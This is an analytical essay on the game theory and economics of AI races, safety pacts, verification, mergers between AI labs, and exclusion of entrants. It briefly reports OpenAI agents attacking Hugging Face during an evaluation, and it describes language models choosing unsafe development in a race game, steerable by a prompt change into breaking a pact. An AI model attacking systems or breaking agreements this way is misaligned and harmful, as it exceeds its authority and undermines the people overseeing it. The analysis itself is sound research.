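If α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, two level firms at the threshold get 0.4 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, so both prefer to pace. But if one firm is slightly ahead and slows down to let the other draw level, the other may keep racing. In one such case the leader gets 0.340, so it would have done better to race from the start.

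Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In this model, firms that are level with each other at the threshold can escape that dilemma because they see each other's progress and can respond. Pacing is an equilibrium whenever it would be more profitable for both firms, though they may still fail to coordinate on it. Below the lower limit, both firms prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

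Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces the extra growth that racing brings. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the limits to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities. Patience also favours pacing if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

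Firms also need to start pacing early enough. If they are already far above the threshold, they would lose a lot of growth by waiting for safety to catch up and would remain in danger while they waited, so they may prefer to keep racing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between the time a firm develops a capability and the time its rival can see it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival is still pacing, and the firm keeps the resulting lead after the rival starts to race too.

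If λ is below the lower limit, pacing fails at any lag, and if λ is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. Between the limits, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a constant danger above the threshold, the longest survivable lag is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Firms that perceive less danger therefore need more visibility into each other's work.

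Outside evaluators can shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. The access Amodei wants to give them could therefore make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep.

An earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops racing can't start again. In this model, slow or noisy monitoring can make endless racing self-enforcing, because news of one firm's stop arrives too late for the other to reciprocate. If each firm thinks its rival is too unlikely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

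The later model leaves out several things that could change its results. It has only two firms, and they can't speed up safety progress by working on it, although that may be the main purpose of slowing down. Progress is also certain in the model, whereas a real lab that sees a rival leap ahead has to work out whether the rival cheated or had a breakthrough. Hidden AI systems in the model do no harm until their developer deploys them, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

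### How much the first defector gains

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a similar choice facing two blocs of states. The guarantees are security processors on AI chips that could prove what a chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

Aarne and Petrie give continued cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first defector would otherwise win, the agreement is stable when

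U(1 − p)q < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, defecting pays only if the defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the figure falls to 56%. The inequality also implies that defecting never pays once p exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is a third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

The paper acknowledges that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look too stable. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74% would fall to 68%, because members would lose less from a failed gamble.

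An agreement is most stable when the first defector gains the least. Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips that only report violations may therefore be better than chips that prevent them. Under a reporting system, a bloc can respond as soon as it learns that the other has broken the rules. If the chips enforce the rules instead, and one bloc discovers how to unlock its own, the other remains restricted until it can do the same. But if the agreement collapses under a reporting system, both blocs have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can start racing immediately.

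### When a state would rather pause

In these models, a member may cheat if it can avoid detection for long enough. But a state that fears catastrophe enough would not want to cheat even if nobody could catch it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work.

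Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. Racing improves its chance of finishing first, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, and its AI then has no chance of escaping control. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states, and winning safely is worth 1.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give three ranges of C for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and small differences in speed matter a lot. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In the middle range, a state that is sure its rival will pause has no reason to race in secret, so verification mainly serves to reassure each state that the other is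 pausing.

The limits fall when speed is a less reliable guide to who will win. Doubling the model's measure of this uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Uncertainty about who will win supports cooperation in this model, unlike uncertainty about where the danger starts, which undermined it in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

Unequal states may end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because a risky sprint is its best chance of overtaking. A moratorium may therefore need to offer more to the state that is behind.

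Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts the cost above the limits in the model. The model also has only one round, so it can't show whether states would keep to a moratorium as they learn more about the danger or each other.

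### Whether partial detection is enough

A common objection to AI pacts is that nobody could verify them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it plausible that states would spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. They would also look for the easiest way to do it, so a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

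Large data centres are hard to hide, but the evidence on smaller ones is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the size of a detectable facility at the equivalent of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. Checking compliance with limits on research also requires other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidates, including ways to find covert projects, monitor high-risk organisations and check how declared chips are used.

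A pact can deter cheating even if monitoring misses some cheats. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that secretly advances needs time w to complete its breakout. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate m, the chance of catching the country in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In the main example, a 32% chance is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. At that chance, the average time to a finding is 31 months, which implies a breakout time of about 12 months.

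If a breakout took only three months, inspectors would need an average time of about eight months to have the same deterrent effect.

Aarne and Petrie's inequality gives a similar answer under plausible assumptions. Suppose a defector has a 90% chance of winning if it isn't detected early and a 50% chance if it is. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, a 40% chance of early detection is enough to make defecting unprofitable.

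A 32% chance of detection may deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and a country will accept monitoring only if the burden is smaller than the benefit it gets from cooperating. Partial detection may therefore be enough against a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but it gives much less protection against one that is overconfident or that values victory more than its rivals realise.

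Members also have to respond to what they find. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the response to future work, while Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses after any detected breach. A threat to race at the first sign of cheating is a strong deterrent, but it could destroy a pact over a false alarm. More inspections after an ambiguous finding would reduce that risk, though they would give a member that is cheating more time.

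### How people behave in an AI race

Verification cannot help much if members break the rules even when other members can see them do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race in which players saw each other's choices after every round. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment.

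The participants raced in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the two were level, each got 50.

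A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no meaningful difference between the 60% and 90% levels. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

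The payoffs help explain why unsafe choices were so common. If both players choose safe development in all nine rounds of a race, each gets 59 points. By making one unsafe choice, a player can win outright and expect about 99 points, even at the highest risk level. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose unsafe development do slightly better than two who always choose safe development.

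The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had just done so. A pact relies on this kind of retaliation to deter cheating, but retaliation also turns one unsafe choice into several.

The effect of falling behind was less clear than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development in a round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and a simpler analysis found no such effect overall. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these tests in advance.

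The players also had no pact to keep and couldn't talk to each other. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment is better evidence of how restraint breaks down between rivals than of whether they would honour an agreement.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Five of the models had these rates over whole races:

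| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 69.9% |

The Gemini models responded to the level of risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

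People also varied more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 followed only two. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did on average, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done, so players with similar averages can respond very differently to a breach.

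The effect of falling behind varied by model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. GPT-5.4 nano's rates were almost the same in both positions, at 87% and 84%.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a round changed the state of the race. This result is weak evidence about the stronger models, which may have understood the game better.

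Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, and the models made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious. An operator could therefore make a compliant agent break the pact by changing a sentence in its prompt. Members of a pact between AI agents would need to check one another's instructions as well as past behaviour.

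## Mergers and partnerships between AI developers

Two labs that merge don't have to verify each other's promises, because one management decides for both. Neither can leave and take the other's models. But the owners will merge only if merging is profitable, and in a standard economic model of competition, most mergers lose money.

### The merger paradox

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that a merger can reduce the merging firms' joint profits. The simplest case is the market in which Ray and Vohra studied cartels, where identical firms choose how much to sell. In suitable units, each sale earns 1 − Q above cost, where Q is total sales, so a firm that sells q makes q(1 − Q). Selling a little more earns the markup of 1 − Q but lowers the price of the q it already sells, so its profit is highest when q = 1 − Q. If n firms all do this, each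 sells 1/(n + 1) at a markup of 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)².

Three firms, A, B and C, each earn 0.063. If A and B merge, the merged firm and C each earn 0.111. A and B earned 0.125 between them before the merger, so merging lowers their combined profit and raises C's.

The loss comes from C's reaction. If C kept selling ¼, the merged firm would cut its sales from ½ to ⅜ and earn 0.141. But C sells more when the price rises, so the merged firm cuts its sales further, until each sells ⅓.

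In general, a merger of m firms out of n pays only if (n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)². With five firms, four must merge just to break even:

| Firms that merge | Their joint profit before | Their joint profit after | Each outsider's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Three | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Four | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Five | 0.139 | 0.250 | – |

### When merging pays

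The merger paradox depends on outsiders responding to a merger by selling more. *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (Deneckere and Davidson, 1985) showed that mergers are profitable when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, because outsiders respond to the merged firm's higher prices by raising their own.

Suppose three labs have no costs, and each one's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus a quarter of its two rivals' combined prices. Each lab earns 0.444 if they all stay separate. If two merge, the outsider still gains more than the members, earning 0.484 while they earn 0.459 each. But if all three merge, they earn 0.5 each, so no lab does better by staying out. In the quantity-setting market, by contrast, a firm does better by staying out while the other two merge.

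Combining assets can also make a merger profitable. In the first model, the merged firm has the same costs as a single firm, so its second plant adds nothing. *Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (Perry and Porter, 1985) instead assumes that firms produce more cheaply when they own more of a scarce asset. A merged firm then owns both partners' assets and is a larger competitor than either was. *Horizontal Mergers* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1990) finds that large enough cost savings can lower the price to customers.

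In the three-firm market, if merging lowers A and B's unit cost by s, their joint profit is (1 + 2s)²/9 and C's profit is (1 − s)²/9. The merger is profitable for A and B if s is above 0.03. C also gains if s is below 0.25, because the price still rises. Above 0.25, the price falls and C is worse off. If the merger instead produces a better model, for which every customer would pay s more, the effect on profits is the same.

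AI developers sell differentiated models and set their own prices, which favours merging. When chips are scarce, capacity limits how much they can sell, which is closer to the quantity-setting model. But a lab that bought a rival would probably use their combined chips to train a better model or serve more customers, so the assumption that merged firms combine their assets seems to fit AI best. Two merged labs also need only one flagship training run. In the three-firm example, a saving equal to 22% of one firm's profit would be enough to make the merger profitable.

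### Holding out for a better price

Owners may still refuse to sell even when a merger would be profitable, because each would rather stay independent while the others merge. In the original three-firm market, A might want to buy both its rivals. If B refuses while C sells, B faces a single competitor and earns 0.111, so it won't accept less, and neither will C. A would have to pay 0.222 for a monopoly worth 0.25, leaving it with 0.028, less than the 0.063 it already earns. Kamien and Zang (1990) concluded in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* that takeovers can monopolise such a market only if it starts with few firms.

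*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how this kind of free riding changes as an industry becomes more concentrated, so one merger affects the prospects of the next. When only two firms are left, no outsider can benefit, and a merger between them is always profitable.

Even a small gain from combining assets weakens an owner's incentive to hold out. If merging lowers unit costs by 0.04, A can pay both owners what they would earn by refusing and still profit. If it lowers them by more than 0.25, an owner who refuses is worse off than if nobody had merged. Labs might then sell because they fear being left behind, and each merger would make the next one easier.

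In *Endogenous Mergers in Concentrated Markets*, Horn and Persson (2001) let all owners negotiate freely and sign binding contracts with side payments. One market structure beats another if the owners who can bring about the change earn more in total under it. In the three-firm market, monopoly beats the alternatives because it earns 0.25 in total, compared with 0.222 for two firms and 0.188 for three. If the law forbids monopoly and merging brings no savings, the three firms stay separate because any two would lose by merging.

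The two models reach different conclusions because an owner in Kamien and Zang's model can expect the others to merge without it, while in Horn and Persson's the others can make the deal depend on everyone joining. For AI, this makes competition law an important reason to expect several developers instead of one. Without it, developers who were free to bargain could well merge into one, particularly if pooling their chips would produce much better models.

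### What developers have done instead

So far, the leading developers have rarely bought one another. Aguirre (2024) profiled 25 companies in the AI supply chain in *On Labs and Fabs* and found that companies at the same stage had mostly expanded by growing internally, while AI labs had formed partnerships with cloud providers. The rarity of acquisitions is consistent with the merger paradox, but also with buyers expecting regulators to object.

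OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to make him OpenAI's chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that Anthropic was excited about the idea at first, but that "practical obstacles" ended the talks (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). Marketing AI Institute reported that Helen Toner, a former board member, disputed Sutskever's claim that she had suggested the merger. The talks were about who would run OpenAI, so they are poor evidence of whether such a merger would have made money.

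In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company, xAI, in a merger that produced SpaceXAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). According to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026), SpaceX also filed plans for a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and Musk told employees that computing in space would be cost-competitive within two or three years. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) focused on the finances of xAI's parent, which had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue.

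SpaceX and xAI didn't sell competing models, so their merger left the number of frontier developers unchanged and didn't benefit rivals by reducing competition. Musk ran both companies, which also made a holdout unlikely. If anything, the merger may have kept an independent competitor in the market.

AI developers have also bought stakes in rivals and sold them computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million AI chips from Google, which owns part of Anthropic and develops competing models. A month later, Microsoft, already a major shareholder in OpenAI, said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and NVIDIA said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

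A stake in a rival has some of the effects of a merger. If A owns 20% of B without controlling it, A competes less hard, because it bears part of the loss when it takes B's customers. In the three-firm market, the stake slightly lowers A and B's combined profit, from 0.125 to 0.1247, and raises C's from 0.063 to 0.069.

Mutual stakes could also make a race safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two teams that each want the whole prize face a 50% chance of disaster. If each owned 20% of the other, a team would get 0.8 of the prize when it won and 0.2 when it lost. This would lower each team's enmity towards the other from 1 to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 33%. With stakes of a third each, both teams would choose complete safety while remaining separate. This assumes that the teams act only on their financial interests. Most stakes also run only one way, from a large technology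 company to a lab, so they give the lab no reason to want its investor's models to succeed.

A lab that depends on a partner's chips can also lose some of its independence. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argues that Microsoft used its infrastructure and contracts to gain control over OpenAI without a formal takeover.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and case-by-case agreements would settle the details.

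The promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival that is close to success is easiest to keep when OpenAI is far behind. Suppose a rival's success is worth half as much to OpenAI as its own, a race ends safely 70% of the time, and assisting the rival raises this to 90%. Assisting is then worth 0.45. If OpenAI has a 20% chance of winning, continuing to race is worth 0.42, so it should assist. If its chance is 50%, racing is worth 0.525, so it should continue. The charter's trigger depends on how close the rival is to success, so it could apply while OpenAI still had nearly an even chance of winning. A share of the rival's proceeds could make up the difference, and the charter's case-by-case agreements could include one.

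Outside investors may also object. Tech Brew reports that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, made keeping the promise his top safety demand in negotiations with Microsoft, then found that the deal let Microsoft veto such a merger. The New Yorker account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* adds that Altman at first denied the provision existed, and that he says he doesn't remember this.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, doesn't repeat it, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in late June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but the labs would remain competitors while they cooperated. In November, OpenAI's *People must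 remain in control of the future* credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge two leading projects.

### Would fewer labs race less?

A merger between AI developers leaves one fewer lab in the race to build more capable models, as well as one fewer competitor in the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab bears only part of the risk it adds by going faster, and each extra rival is one more lab it can take the prize from.

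The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan set the strength of competition using a case in which three labs use 50% of their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumed these three figures or took them from a scenario. Given these inputs, two labs would use 11% of their compute for capability research, finish in about 28 months and face a 53% risk. Four labs would use 95% and face an 81% risk.

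These results don't quite describe a merger, because each lab in the model has the same amount of compute however many labs there are, while a merged lab would have twice as much. By Gan's formulas, a lab with twice the compute that used the same 11% share would finish in about 23 months instead of 28. That is still slower than the 18 months of the three-lab race, but the merged lab and its smaller rival might each use a different share.

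Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace that suits them jointly, taking 69 months with a 6% risk of catastrophe. They would slow down because no lab could get ahead by going faster, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. However, Gan assumes that sharing doesn't make research more productive. If it does, and most reasons for pooling depend on that, sharing could speed the labs up even while it removes their motive to race. A pool of only some labs would also still be competing with the rest.

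### Kapelko's matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Eduard Kapelko, June 2026) models labs that deploy once their value crosses a threshold. In this model, sharing leads labs to deploy sooner.

Fear of being second can lead a lab to deploy its AI even when it expects to lose by doing so. The lab that deploys first pays a launch cost I. If the AI is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value V and the leader gets the rest, which is most of it. If the AI is unsafe, both labs lose D. When the probability that the AI is safe is π, a lab prefers leading to following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but leading has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Between these two values, labs deploy even though the leader expects a loss. The paper calls this range the Suicide Region, following earlier work by Tan.

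If I is 10, D is 100, S is 20% and π is 80%, the region runs from about 21 to 47. Two labs valued at 18 each have no reason to deploy yet. If they pool their resources and each gains 20%, their values rise to 21.6, which is inside the region. Once either lab deploys, both expect to lose about 16.

Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that arranges such deals, charges a fee for each one and spends the proceeds on alignment research. The fee is Pigouvian, meaning that it equals the harm the deal would cause:

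r = λe^(−λτ) · D · 2(k − 1)/μ

λ is the rate at which safety research makes deployment safer, and τ is the time spent on it before deployment. The first term is therefore the safety lost by deploying slightly earlier. The value of each lab grows at rate μ, and k measures how well the labs complement each other, so the last term represents how much time the deal saves. For two equal labs, each deploys only about (k − 1)/μ sooner. The doubling is right if D is each lab's own loss, but then the fee leaves out the harm to everyone else.

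If it takes 24 months of safety research to reach a π of 80%, and the labs grow by 5% a month, the fee in the example is 10.7. The labs would gain only 7.2 from the deal, so they would refuse it. Their refusal prevents a dangerous deal but raises no money for safety. If D were 50, the fee would be 5.4 and the labs would pay. Better partners don't change whether the labs pay, because a higher k raises the gain and the fee in the same proportion. The matchmaker therefore collects money when the danger is moderate but not when it is very high.

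A high fee also gives labs more reason to deal directly. Kapelko assumes that direct deals cost too much because labs must find compatible assets, agree on intellectual property and check that the other side complies. In support, Kapelko cites *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which calls for labs to cooperate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. The matchmaker can exclude labs that bypass it from future deals, but this deters them only if they expect to make many more.

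Recent evidence on how hard it is for AI developers to make direct deals is mixed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described a plan that later fell through, and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that it had reached the contracts stage. Competition law makes such deals harder. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements. But OpenAI revealed in September that it had been working directly with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Google's chip deal with Anthropic shows that rivals can also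 trade compute without an intermediary.

### Whether the fee buys safety

The matchmaker helps only if its spending makes AI safer faster than it makes AI more capable. Alignment research can do both, since a better understanding of how a model works may also show how to improve it. Kapelko uses ρ for the share of the spending that ends up advancing capabilities. Above a critical value of ρ, no amount of spending closes the Suicide Region before the leading lab deploys. The critical value is lower when more safety work remains and higher when deployment is further away.

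That result uses a simplified measure of safety. In the paper's stricter version, any leakage into capabilities eventually makes extra money harmful. Quadrupling the spending then only halves the time needed to make AI safe, but it cuts the time to deployment to about a quarter once leakage drives most of the growth in capabilities.

The proposed safeguard is to fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability across benchmarks. This test is imperfect. A safety score can rise with capability just because stronger models do better on most tests, even if the research behind it doesn't advance capabilities. Research with no such correlation could still hasten deployment by making a lab more confident. The paper acknowledges that there is no standard test for research into how models work, and that some leakage is unavoidable.

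It argues that even a badly run fund would do no worse than today's safety funding, which nobody screens in this way. That comparison covers only how the money is spent. The matchmaker also arranges deals that would not otherwise have happened, and each one does harm by bringing deployment closer, even if the money does no good.

Even spending that goes entirely to safety may achieve less than it seems to. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change their behaviour. But the labs respond to safer conditions by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. Kapelko leaves out this response. With it included, the fee would have to be higher to offset the same danger, which would give labs still more reason to avoid it.

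## Incumbent coalitions that keep entrants out

Labs can pool resources to build a better model or to stop anyone else from building one, and either can leave an outsider with no customers. Three labs that pool their chips and train the best model on the market have beaten their rivals, but if they buy chips they don't need so that a fourth lab can't train a model, they have excluded it. A rough test is whether the labs would take the same step if it had no effect on their rivals. They would still train a better model, because customers will pay for it, but they wouldn't buy chips to leave idle. A long-term contract for chips is harder to classify, since it secures a lab's own supply and also leaves less for everyone else.

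### Paying customers to stay away

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, studied contracts whose only purpose is to keep a competitor out. An established seller has 100 customers, and a rival needs at least 15 to operate efficiently. If 86 customers promise to buy only from the established seller, the rival stays away.

An older argument held that such contracts cannot be profitable for the seller. Suppose the seller earns 10 from each customer if it keeps its monopoly, and the monopoly price costs each customer 14. Customers lose more than the seller gains because they buy less at the higher price. Each customer would therefore want a payment of 14 to sign. Paying 86 customers would cost 1,204, but the monopoly is worth only 1,000.

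But the seller may not have to pay the customers to sign. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so they lose nothing by signing. All 100 might sign without payment, even though they would all be better off if they all refused.

Approaching customers one at a time can also make exclusion cheaper. Suppose the seller needs 90 signatures, which would cost 1,260 at the full price. After paying the first 70 customers 14 each, or 980 in total, it would be willing to pay another 280 for the last 20 signatures, because they would secure a profit of 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those customers know that refusing won't bring in a rival, so they sign for nothing.

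Segal and Whinston (2000) showed that a seller who can offer customers different terms need not rely on the customers' failure to coordinate to keep out a rival. With the same figures, the seller could afford to pay 71 customers in full, enough to keep out a rival that needs 30. The seller has to pay fewer customers when the rival needs more of them to enter.

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested these ideas in an experiment. Letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make them all the same offer. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers.

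Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed in a later reply, *Naked Exclusion*, that exclusion is normally unprofitable and works only under limited conditions, such as a minimum efficient scale. Frontier AI seems to meet that condition, because a developer has to pay for a very large training run before it sells anything. It is less clear that customers would promise to use only one developer's models when they can switch between several. Suppliers of chips and computing power are fewer than customers and probably matter more.

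### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can also gain from weakening a competitor without driving it out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitor gives up, in exchange for uncertain profits later. A company that makes its competitor's inputs more expensive can raise its own prices or sales immediately. This is profitable if the price it can charge at its current level of sales rises by more than its own average cost.

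In the quantity-setting market used for mergers, suppose firms A and B are the only sellers. If a change raises A's unit cost by a and B's by b, A's profit becomes (1 − 2a + b)²/9. A therefore gains whenever B's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as A's.

*Exclusion and Antitrust* describes how, in 1914, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with several utilities to withhold power from its competitors, although it bought no power from them itself. AI developers need electricity and memory as well as chips, and a shortage of any one of these can stop a training run. To keep entrants out, incumbents would only have to control the supply of whichever was scarcest.

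### When idle chips pay for themselves

Suppose 100 units of compute exist, suppliers sell them in blocks of 5, and an entrant needs 30 units to train a competitive model. Three incumbents use 60 units between them, which leaves 40, so the entrant can buy what it needs. If each incumbent reserves one more block and leaves it idle, only 25 units remain and the entrant stays out.

At $1 billion a unit, the 15 idle units cost $15 billion. If entry would reduce the incumbents' joint profit by $24 billion, or $8 billion each, the reserve is worth buying. Each incumbent is willing to hold its block if the other two hold theirs, because dropping it would save $5 billion but lose $8 billion. But if the others reserve nothing, an incumbent would have to buy all three blocks itself, and it would not spend $15 billion to protect $8 billion. So either all three incumbents might reserve a block or none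 might.

The reserve is also vulnerable to an offer from the entrant. Suppose the entrant expects to make $10 billion after paying for the first 25 units, and offers one incumbent $9 billion for its idle block. The incumbent loses $8 billion to the new competition but comes out $1 billion ahead, so it sells. The other two lose $8 billion each and get nothing. Each incumbent would rather sell than have another one sell, and an incumbent that expects someone else to sell will accept almost any price. The incumbents' failure to coordinate therefore helps the entrant, whereas in *Naked Exclusion* a failure to coordinate helped the seller.

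If there were only two incumbents, each would lose $12 billion from entry, more than the entrant could pay. With n equal incumbents, one can gain by selling whenever the entrant's expected profit is more than 1/n of the incumbents' joint loss. A coalition that keeps entrants out is therefore fragile when it has many members, and a merger can make it much more durable.

Economists have asked more generally whether incumbents leave the work of deterring entrants to each other. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that incumbents don't underinvest in deterrence, and may even keep an entrant out when they would all earn more by letting it in. Kovenock, in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, explains that firms in Gilbert and Vives's model sell identical products and deter entry by committing to high output.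 The price is the same however the firms divide that output, so each wants as large a share as possible. If their products differ enough, producing more lowers a firm's own price more sharply, and the firms may let an entrant in even though they would all gain from keeping it out.

Incumbents have a stronger reason to free ride when the chips sit idle, because idle chips earn nothing. If the incumbents used the extra 15 units to serve customers, each might want to have them. Customers would get more AI at a lower price, at least for a while, and it would be hard to tell exclusion from ordinary competition.

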